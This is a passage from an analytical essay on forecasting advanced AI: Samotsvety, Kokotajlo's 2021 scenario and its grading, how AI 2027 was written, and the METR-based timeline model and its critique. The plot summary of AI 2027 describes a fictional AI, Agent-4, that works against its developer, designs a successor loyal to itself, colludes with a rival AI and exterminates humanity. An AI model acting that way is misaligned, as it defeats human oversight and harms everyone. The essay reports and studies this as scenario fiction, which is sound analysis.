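σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* ].

Averaging eleven uncorrelated forecasts reduces the variance to an eleventh of a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 0.64, so the eleven forecasters are about as useful as one and a half independent ones. The 0.6 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the true correlation. Adding more forecasters from the same circle would help very little, because the variance can never fall below ρσ², the correlation times the variance of a single forecast.

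Forecasters had good reason to read Carlsmith's report, which was among the most careful treatments of the question. Refusing to read it for the sake of independence would only have left them less informed. Lifland gives such reading as a reason for preferring Samotsvety to Metaculus on AI risk. He guessed that fewer than one in five of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done comparable work. He also argued that Metaculus users gain by making shallow forecasts on many questions, and that anyone can open an account.

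Lifland gave the group's record a smaller role than its reputation might suggest when he ranked whom to defer to on existential risk from AI, in a list Samotsvety published with the 2022 forecasts. He put first people who seem to have great judgment and have spent a very long time on the question, naming Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose report estimated when AI would match the brain's computing power. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts came second and a pool of superforecasters third. He admitted to bias in placing Samotsvety above the superforecasters but said that experience had made him fairly confident in that order. Fourth were AI experts with good judgment who had not spent much time forecasting the risk, though he thought they might belong as high as second. He gave little weight to anything else, including surveys of AI researchers, most of whom in his view had incoherent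 opinions because they did not see such forecasting as their job.

So Lifland ranked long study of the subject above a measured forecasting record, provided the person also had good judgment. He inferred the good judgment of the people at the top of his list from their work rather than from a tournament score.

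## How the AI 2027 scenario was written, 2021–2025

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster, like Carlsmith's or Cotra's, rests on written work rather than tournament scores. In August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, he published *What 2026 looks like*. The essay is a history of AI from 2022 to 2026, written in advance, and he later used much the same method for *AI 2027*.

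### The 2021 essay

The essay began at an online workshop run by AI Impacts, a small think tank, where people wrote short accounts of the future against a timer. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo recalls that many participants treated it as a fiction exercise and described a day in a character's life. He wrote a timeline instead, then spent roughly two months of half-time work turning it into the essay.

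Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, assumed it had all come true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. Each year is therefore a kind of conditional forecast, though without a probability. He worked forward to avoid what most storytellers do, which is start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. Some events seemed implausible to him even as he wrote them, but he kept them when he could think of nothing better.

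The published essay stops just before 2027, the year in which AI systems took over the world in Kokotajlo's unfinished draft. He found takeover difficult to write about and put the earlier years online first. His median year for advanced AI was then about 2029. In a later note, he warned that many readers who expected such AI to take twenty years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing where it led.

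When the essay appeared, ChatGPT's release was more than a year away and few people outside the field had talked to an AI. Kokotajlo predicted that companies would be selling entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022, that training the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and that the United States and China would be in a full-scale struggle over chips by 2024. For 2025, he predicted that developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering. He expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026.

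In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 claims about the first three years and graded each one.

| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post gives the totals of the last two columns as 8 and 6, which it added incorrectly.) The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year builds on guesses about the year before. The claims that most impressed the grader were that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to repay training costs within about a year, that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of 2023, and that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Two of the worst misses were the predictions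 that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

The grader used a scale that Yagudin's company, Arb Research, had used to score the predictions of famous futurists. A claim gets 2 points if right, 1 if partly right and 0 if wrong. The post reports an average of 1.43 for Kokotajlo, although the counts in its table imply 1.34. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 in Arb's study, but the comparison favors Kokotajlo because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

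The grader spent about an hour on the exercise, relied mostly on intuition and had to grade some very loose claims, including "The hype is building". Several scores changed after Eli Lifland, by then Kokotajlo's colleague, commented on them. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to his claims, so the essay has no Brier score.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay's predictions for the last two years in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had the broad direction right for 2025. Developers did turn to models that reason at length before answering, and to agents that can browse the web and use a computer. Safety researchers did build artificial situations that tempted models to misbehave, and then argued about what the results meant. His prediction that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant also held up.

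He was wrong about how companies would build the agents. He expected them to train language models on games, particularly Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Instead, they trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. An AI had already learned to play Diplomacy well in 2022. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, and told Collier that he should have worked out how expensive it is for a model to process so many images.

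Kokotajlo's largest error was about politics. In the essay, AI-driven propaganda and censorship divide the internet by 2026 into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, and a religious coalition builds its own email and payment systems. Nothing so drastic happened. He thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda too, though he points out that people who run covert campaigns don't publish their results.

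With 2026 nearly over, Kokotajlo has still done better on the technology than on society's response to it, as the grader noticed in the early years. He also underestimated how capable the models would become. He predicted helpful assistants and entertaining companions for 2026, but not agents that can do a full day of a skilled programmer's work, which now exist.

### One successful essay as a credential

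The essay became part of the case for taking *AI 2027* seriously. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* acknowledges that Kokotajlo got many things wrong but calls the essay "surprisingly successful". The print edition, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), credits the team with "an excellent track record in forecasting". Scott Alexander went further in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, writing of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", and then listing several exceptions.

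People talk about this essay because it turned out well, so its success is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if somebody had singled out Kokotajlo in 2021. Suppose anyone who writes such an essay has a 5% chance of doing this well by luck. If a hundred people write one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and readers will remember the successful essay. If ten people write one, the chance is about 40%.

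There were probably few rival scenarios, because few people write dated scenarios. Even when the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, later held a contest for alternative scenarios, it received only about fifteen entries, most of them poor. With so few attempts, luck is not a very good explanation for the essay's success, but there is also nothing to compare the essay with. In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a scenario of their own from that year that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a reasonable demand, since a relative Brier score also compares forecasts with one another, but such a score requires a crowd of forecasters.

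The 19 correct claims also count for less than 19 independent successes, because many of them depended on the single assumption that companies would keep training large language models and find people willing to pay for them.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that dozens of people could probably have written an equally accurate essay, but most were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If he is right, the essay's success is less evidence of any special talent of his than of good judgment in a circle of people who followed the field closely. That still supports *AI 2027*, which came from the same circle, but the two scenarios could also share blind spots.

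When Collier asked how far the essay should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers a shorter period, which makes it easier to predict, but it includes far more technological change. The essay described AI's progress from predicting text to acting as an agent. *AI 2027* goes on to large organisations of agents, models that never stop learning, new designs and AI that rapidly improves itself. Its later chapters also depend on how governments, spies and the public respond, the kind of thing Kokotajlo had predicted least well.

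### Drafting and review

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, where his work included scenario planning. The job limited what he could say in public, so he did not publish the promised sequel. He left in 2024, called publicly for the leading AI companies to be more transparent, and founded the AI Futures Project.

Lifland had meanwhile been looking for ways to combine scenarios with forecasts. He and Charlie Griffin ran a workshop, described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024), in which each participant wrote a five-stage account of the path from the present to superintelligence. Participants then met in groups of three to question and revise their accounts. For example, they asked one another what their median year for superintelligence would be if the first three stages of a given scenario had come true. If the answer hardly differs from a participant's present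 median, those stages contain little that would change their mind about the timing.

*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview by Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, describes in detail who did what. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, joined around the middle of that year. All three worked full-time and contributed to every part. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the main plot. Toward the end, Larsen did much of the drafting while Lifland focused on the supporting forecasts. Romeo Dean, a master's student in computer science at Harvard, worked part-time. He forecast computing power and security and helped write those parts of the story.

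Kokotajlo and colleagues used his method from 2021, with shorter steps. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to the end. By their account, they then threw the draft away and started again "many times." The version that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024.

Real events kept overtaking the drafts. The authors expected to have to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, until they realised they would publish after it. In an early draft, California passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation. In the story, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that they had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and picked the best guess.

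If the authors had always chosen the most likely next event as they wrote each period, the story would have been too calm. Lifland gave Filan the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. A story with at least one is therefore more likely than a story with none. The authors tried to allow for this without an exact rule, and Lifland thinks they probably included too few surprises. Any particular surprise would have been unlikely, and critics could have singled it out.

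Hundreds of people read drafts, and more than a hundred commented in the largest round, at the end of December 2024. AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks about eighty of them by name, including Carlsmith and Cotra, whom Lifland had ranked highest in 2022 on his list of people to trust on AI risk. It also thanks Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is near, so being thanked does not imply agreement with the scenario.

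Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. He takes no credit for the forecast itself. Lifland said Alexander spent much less time on the project than the other authors but was probably a very large part of its success.

In the finished story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents that speed up its own research. China steals one of them in February 2027, and by March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding of a leading lab's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Progress accelerates, and by September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in October somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee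 of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system while China is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, written later to show a more hopeful outcome, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, its systems turn out to be trustworthy, and people stay in control, though power passes to a small group of executives and officials.

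### The tabletop exercise

When the authors reached the strangest part of 2027, they stopped writing and played it out as a game. They had run about 25 such games by the time they published. They considered turning one into the scenario but decided to write their own scenario and borrow ideas from the games.

Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. The players play governments, companies and the AI systems, and a game master decides what follows from their moves. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The AI Futures Project chose April 2027 because it considered this the last point in the story that felt anything like a robust prediction. After that, it expected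 major governments to consider extreme measures.

Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not others.

The games are useful for finding possibilities that Kokotajlo's team had missed. In his favourite example, someone proposed using very capable AI to build a lie detector that works. This made a treaty between the United States and China far easier to trust, because each side could question the other's leaders every day about cheating. The president also used the device to test the loyalty of people in his own government, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that his team hadn't thought about this before.

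But the games can't show how likely any of this is. If 3 out of 30 games ended in a world war, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, even if the games were a random sample of possible futures. They aren't. Every game starts with a superhuman coder and a successful theft, so none can test whether either will happen. The outcome also depends on who is playing and on quick decisions by the game master. And players don't face the real consequences that a president would face for starting a war.

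The exercise and the story also influenced each other, so a game that goes much as the scenario does is only weak support for the scenario. The think tank RAND claims less for its own games about artificial general intelligence. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, researchers ran 26 two-hour games, usually with 10 to 16 players, between April 2025 and May 2026 to find out which problems worried the players and what preparations governments might need. Games can provide findings of this kind about their players. In nearly every RAND game, for instance, players feared that AI would displace workers faster than retraining schemes could respond.

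### What the forecasters supplied

Samotsvety as a group neither wrote *AI 2027* nor gave it a pooled forecast, but some of its members took part as individuals.

Lifland had by far the largest role, as one of the main authors. Astral Codex Ten introduced him as a superforecaster, though Samotsvety does not list him as one. He ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard.

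FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts through four people:

- Tom Liptay, its director of forecasting, who has a doctorate in AI and cognitive science
- Finn Hambly, a forecaster with a background in theoretical physics and AI alignment
- Sergio Abriola, a mathematician who ranks among the top forecasters on Metaculus
- Tolga Bilge, a superforecaster and policy researcher who belongs to Samotsvety

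FutureSearch co-wrote the timeline forecast, which gives probabilities for when the superhuman coder will arrive. It also contributed estimates of takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to AI far better than people at every cognitive task. Finally, it studied whether the leading AI company could reach $100 billion in revenue by mid-2027, which the scenario assumes in order to explain how OpenBrain pays for its computers. FutureSearch described the most likely way this could happen but did not predict that it would.

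On the day *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch published *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, in which Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) wrote that the events in the story, even if they happened as described, would come much later. They gave three reasons. Experiments in the real world can take weeks or months however fast the AI thinks. OpenAI, the most likely model for OpenBrain, seemed more interested in selling to consumers than in devoting most of its resources to AI for its own use. A slower course of events would also give the US government more time to step in. Schwarz and colleagues thought this last point might be the most important, and reported that *AI 2027* had left it out for the sake of the narrative.

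The outside forecasters who took part put "significant probability" on a superhuman coder arriving soon, but said openly that they thought AI 2027 moved too fast.

The authors also thank Nuño Sempere, Jonathan Mann and Bilge, three members of Samotsvety, as reviewers, so these forecasters contributed twice. The acknowledgement shows that experienced forecasters read the text, but it doesn't record what they said or whether the authors took their advice.

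### Which numbers shaped the story

The AI 2027 website presents the story alongside research supplements full of numbers. Filan asked Lifland whether the team had done the calculations before writing the story, and Lifland's answer was different for each forecast.

Dean finished most of the work on computing power early, and AI 2027 used the results directly in its story. These numbers were also the easiest to revise, because a modest change in the size of a data centre doesn't affect the plot.

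The authors also forecast what goals an advanced AI would have before writing that part of the story. They didn't know the answer, so they wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In the story, training teaches the AI that things like knowledge and influence are useful for almost any task, and it comes to value them for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader could easily miss how unsure he was, since the story describes what Agent-4 wants in some detail.

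The authors finished the timeline and takeoff forecasts after much of the plot was in place, but the takeoff forecast still helped them space the milestones. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, AI that can do every part of AI research in August, AI vastly better than the best human researcher in November, and superintelligence in December. To estimate each gap, the authors first asked how long the step would take with only humans doing the research, and then how much AI would speed it up. They called the resulting pace roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, superintelligence would arrive 45 months after the superhuman coder instead of nine, at the end of 2030.

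The scenario's main date hardly changed. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication, and his colleagues' medians were later still. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting. Alexander wrote in his launch post that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal (single most likely) year and "because it would be annoying to change".

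The timeline forecast, to which the outside forecasters contributed most directly, had little effect on the date in the title. Lifland said the late forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The year came from Kokotajlo's judgment in 2024. He believed that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train it for those. He also knew of no benchmark that looked likely to remain hard for AI beyond 2027.

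## The timeline forecasts behind AI 2027 and the dispute over them, 2025

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) hardly affected the date in the title of *AI 2027*, but it was the main published argument that the date was plausible. It estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder for its own use. Nikola Jurkovic, of Harvard University, was also a part-time intern at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and helped write the METR paper on which much of the forecast rests. FutureSearch's forecasters supplied a third set of numbers. The forecast is conditional on no war, pandemic, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown interfering.

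To count as a superhuman coder, an AI system must do the coding involved in AI research, in any researcher's specialty, on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, each finishing a month of the best engineer's coding in about a day. The definition includes writing the code for an experiment but not choosing which experiment to run, so the company might still depend on people for ideas.

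### What METR measured

An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, from one-second questions about files to programming jobs of up to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The team then gave each AI model about eight attempts at each task and fitted a curve to its successes:

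*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *β*(log *h* − log *t*).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon for 80% success was usually four to six times shorter. If it was five times shorter for o3, the formula gives o3 an 80% chance of success on 22-minute tasks and a 22% chance on eight-hour ones.

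Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds to nearly two hours, doubling every 207 days. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate. Growth seemed faster from 2024, though there were few data points. Kwa and colleagues extended the long-term trend and expected the 50% horizon to reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The human times are a rough measure of difficulty. They include only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail but the rest finish in an hour counts as a one-hour task. They also depend on familiarity, since outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate.

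Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in AI time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes is poor evidence that growth will stay fast beyond that range.

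### Extending the trend

Lifland and Jurkovic's first method starts from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's 7 months for the whole period and the 2.5 to 3.5 months that more recent data suggested.

The forecasters also had to estimate how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was about 250 working hours, or a month and a half. He noted that METR's human participants would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes if judged the same way, so an AI might overtake them well before it could do year-long projects. Lifland thought that six months would be enough on real work, but that the horizon would have to be much longer on METR's scale because METR's tasks were tidy and its human times were slow. His median was ten work-years, or 20,000 hours, with an 80% interval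 from one month to 1,200 years.

Getting from a quarter of an hour to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, which take 45 months at 4.5 months each. Getting to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. But both forecasters thought it quite possible that doublings would speed up even without help from AI researchers, and in that case they made each one 10% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes time *T*, then *n* doublings take

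*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

The two assumptions give these results, counted from April 2025 and before any further adjustment. The last two rows use METR's long-run doubling time for comparison.

| Doubling time | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months, constant | 45 months (early 2029) | 73 months (mid-2031) |
| 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time | 29 months (late 2027) | 37 months (spring 2028) |
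| 7 months, constant | 70 months (early 2031) | 114 months (late 2034) |
| 7 months, then 10% shorter each time | 46 months (early 2029) | 57 months (early 2030) |

The two requirements differ by a factor of about 80. That difference puts the forecasters' dates 28 months apart if each doubling takes 4.5 months, but only about eight months apart if the doublings accelerate. The shape of the curve therefore matters more than the requirement, and the forecasters largely guessed at it. Lifland gave 45% to acceleration, 45% to steady doubling and 10% to a slowdown, while Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. Lifland later told AXRP that acceleration had seemed right to him, but he gave it the same weight as steady doubling because he knew of little evidence for it and other people disagreed.

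Three adjustments follow. Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds about four months. Companies have better models in-house than they release, which subtracts about one month. The largest adjustment is for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland estimated that AI tools were already making algorithmic research (finding better ways to build and train models) about 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and computing power for the other half, so a superhuman coder would make overall progress (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

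A computer program drew a value for each uncertain input from the forecaster's range, calculated an arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times. Both forecasters' median dates were in 2027, with Lifland's in August.

### Adding up the gaps

An AI with a long horizon on tidy tasks might still not be a good engineer at a real company. The second method is meant to estimate what such an AI would still lack. It starts with five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a score of 1.5, roughly the best human's average, as "saturation".

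The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put saturation in 2026, but they had to guess the curve's upper limit. The simulation used each forecaster's own date range rather than the curve itself, though the curve informed those ranges. Lifland and FutureSearch used an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

From there, the forecasters estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each further step would take. Their medians were:

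| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to the company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
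| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The program then shortened the calendar time to allow for AI's help with research. It also halved the growth of computing power from 2029 and slowed the growth in the number of researchers from about 2028, on the assumption that companies could not keep expanding so fast. A forecast with longer gaps is more likely to extend into that slowdown. The median arrival dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

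Lifland gave this method much more weight than the first because it makes the missing abilities explicit, though it also requires more guesses. For example, he estimated three months for large codebases by taking two doublings at three months each, then halving the total because the other demands of the task would stay fixed.

### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch compared its estimates with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's and explained each disagreement. Most of the difference comes from four gaps.

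The largest disagreement, at 14 months, was over AI working without supplied feedback. Developers train AI on tasks where a person, another model or an automatic test can quickly judge the answer. For a project that takes a person six months, Schwarz found it hard to see how a company could produce training examples or check results much faster. FutureSearch also noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that improves its work by constant trial and error loses more than a person does when there is no score to check. Lifland expected an AI that could manage very long projects to have learned most of what it needed for vague ones, though he said that AI's progress on benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him more than its effect on real work.

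FutureSearch allowed ten more months for unforeseen difficulties. Schwarz thought the most likely one was communication among agents about who does which part, which approach to try first and how to put the pieces together. FutureSearch added another eight months for large codebases because it doubted that anyone could extrapolate from small programs to a 20,000-line change in a program of half a million lines. Such a change might require a new way of training.

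The remaining seven months concerned cost and speed. Lifland and Jurkovic relied partly on Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance had typically fallen about fiftyfold a year. FutureSearch expected the price to fall closer to tenfold a year.

FutureSearch was more optimistic than the other two about month-long tasks, so its later date did not come from a general habit of adding time. All three then adjusted for influences outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy, and gave these "all-things-considered" forecasts:

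| Forecaster | Median year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026–2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The adjustment added about one year to Jurkovic's date, two to Lifland's and nearly two to FutureSearch's. It was a judgment made after the calculation, and it moved Lifland's and FutureSearch's dates by more than most of the individual gaps did.

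### The dispute over the accelerating curve

In June 2025 a pseudonymous physicist called titotal published a long critique arguing that the model was bad and that people shouldn't base life decisions on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time. The AI Futures Project replied in full in December with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Titotal mainly criticized the accelerating curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, or 45 months if the first takes 4.5. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the beginning of 2029, whatever its starting length. If AI in April 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes (60 billion times shorter), reaching Lifland's ten work-years with steady doubling would take nearly 20 years instead of six. With acceleration,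 it would take 45 months instead of 37.

Lifland replies that anyone who changes the starting horizon must also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, they must be harder at shorter horizons. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then begin by doubling every 16 years and need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This resolves the paradox, but it also shows that the prediction depends on the current doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The original forecast included no uncertainty about the 10%.

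Lifland gives two reasons for expecting acceleration. First, an AI better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The April forecast mentioned this argument only in a footnote and called it unclear, since even a very capable AI's success rate might keep falling on longer tasks. By December Lifland found it more convincing, partly because he had specified that the AI gets more time and computing power for longer tasks. Second, very long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a thousand-year project needs little more skill to manage a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require much new specialised knowledge.

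Both arguments make it likely that the curve steepens eventually, but they don't show that it was already steepening in 2025 or that it steepens by 10% per doubling. When Filan asked on AXRP why the horizon should become infinite around 2027 and not 2053, Lifland said this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation, along with wide disagreement over the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

Lifland also tested the 10% against his own intuition by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be before working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied about 30%. By these estimates, 10% was too high for short tasks and too low for long ones,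 and he expected strong acceleration only once horizons reached weeks or months. A later analysis by Nguyen and Fithian is partly consistent with this. For tasks longer than 30 minutes, they found that difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, with no clear sign that doublings became easier at longer lengths, but their data do not reach the lengths at which Lifland expected a marked change.

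Past measurements can't settle the matter. Titotal drew several different curves through METR's data and got very different futures, and the AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique. A single new measurement can also support more than one trend. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, that is a doubling time of about seven months. The simulation's clock started in April, and on that clock the doubling time is about 5.3 months. (The *Response* gives about four, having miscounted the months.)

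### Corrections to the model

Lifland had already revised his forecasts once before titotal's critique appeared. On 7 May 2025, following suggestions from a reader named Peter Johnson, he changed how both methods handled the returns to research. In the new version, each doubling of total research effort brought the same amount of progress, so further gains became harder as past work accumulated. This delayed his median by 13 months in the first method and 8 in the second. He also made acceleration more likely at longer horizons and added uncertainty about its strength. Together, the changes moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

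Titotal then found a problem by running the model backwards. Its formula for AI's contribution to research implied that a few years earlier, AI tools had made research slower than it would have been without them. Lifland traced this to an error in the code. He had meant the *extra* speed from AI to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 today to 7.5 with a superhuman coder, and to be added to a human pace of 1. The program instead made the whole figure grow by a constant percentage, from 1.1 to 8.5. If *x* is the fraction of the required progress already made, the two versions are

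intended: 1 + 0.1 × 75ˣ; actual: 1.1 × 7.7ˣ.

The intended and actual formulas agree at the start and the end but differ in between. Halfway, the intended formula gives a research speed of 1.87 and the actual one gives 3.06. If a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace, roughly the median in the first method, then *x* is −0.4 at two years' progress before the start. There the intended formula gives a plausible 1.02, but the actual one gives 0.49, as if AI had halved the speed of research. Going forward, with algorithms making up half of all progress, the 60 months of progress take about 39 months by the intended formula and 31 by the actual one. In the full simulation, correcting the error delayed the median by about nine months.

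Together with the May changes, the correction moved Lifland's median in the first method to November 2029, more than two years later than in the published version. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which was still substantial. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each from a bounty fund it had advertised for critics.

The corrected model also matched past time horizons better in the accelerating case. The *Response to titotal's critique* attributes much of this improvement to luck, since nobody on the team had compared the curve with past data before publication. It admits that the comparison would have exposed the error.

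The team also accepted other criticisms. It agreed that the RE-Bench part of the second method had no real purpose and dropped it from the next model. It also acknowledged that a chart shown with the story, in which time horizons rose to years by March 2027, did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland had meant to draw a simplified curve in which each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but a separate coding error changed its shape and made growth faster in 2025. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo then cited new METR results that fell near this curve as support for AI 2027, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. The team argues that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have supported a short timeline even more strongly. That is a fair defence of their conclusion about the speed of growth, but the results provided little evidence about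 acceleration, which was the disputed part.

Titotal and Lifland still disagreed about whether to use such a model at all. Titotal wanted strong theory or successful tests against data before anyone acted on one, and advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that everyone acts on some forecast anyway. A student deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on what the job will be worth afterwards, even without putting a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, praises titotal's technical work but observes that titotal was far more confident about this philosophical point than about AI's timing. Lifland's argument is a persuasive case for making estimates, but a weaker one for preferring a simulation with many guessed inputs to a plain range of dates. The simulation did have the advantage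 that titotal could run its code, which made mistakes easier to find.

### What the forecasters added

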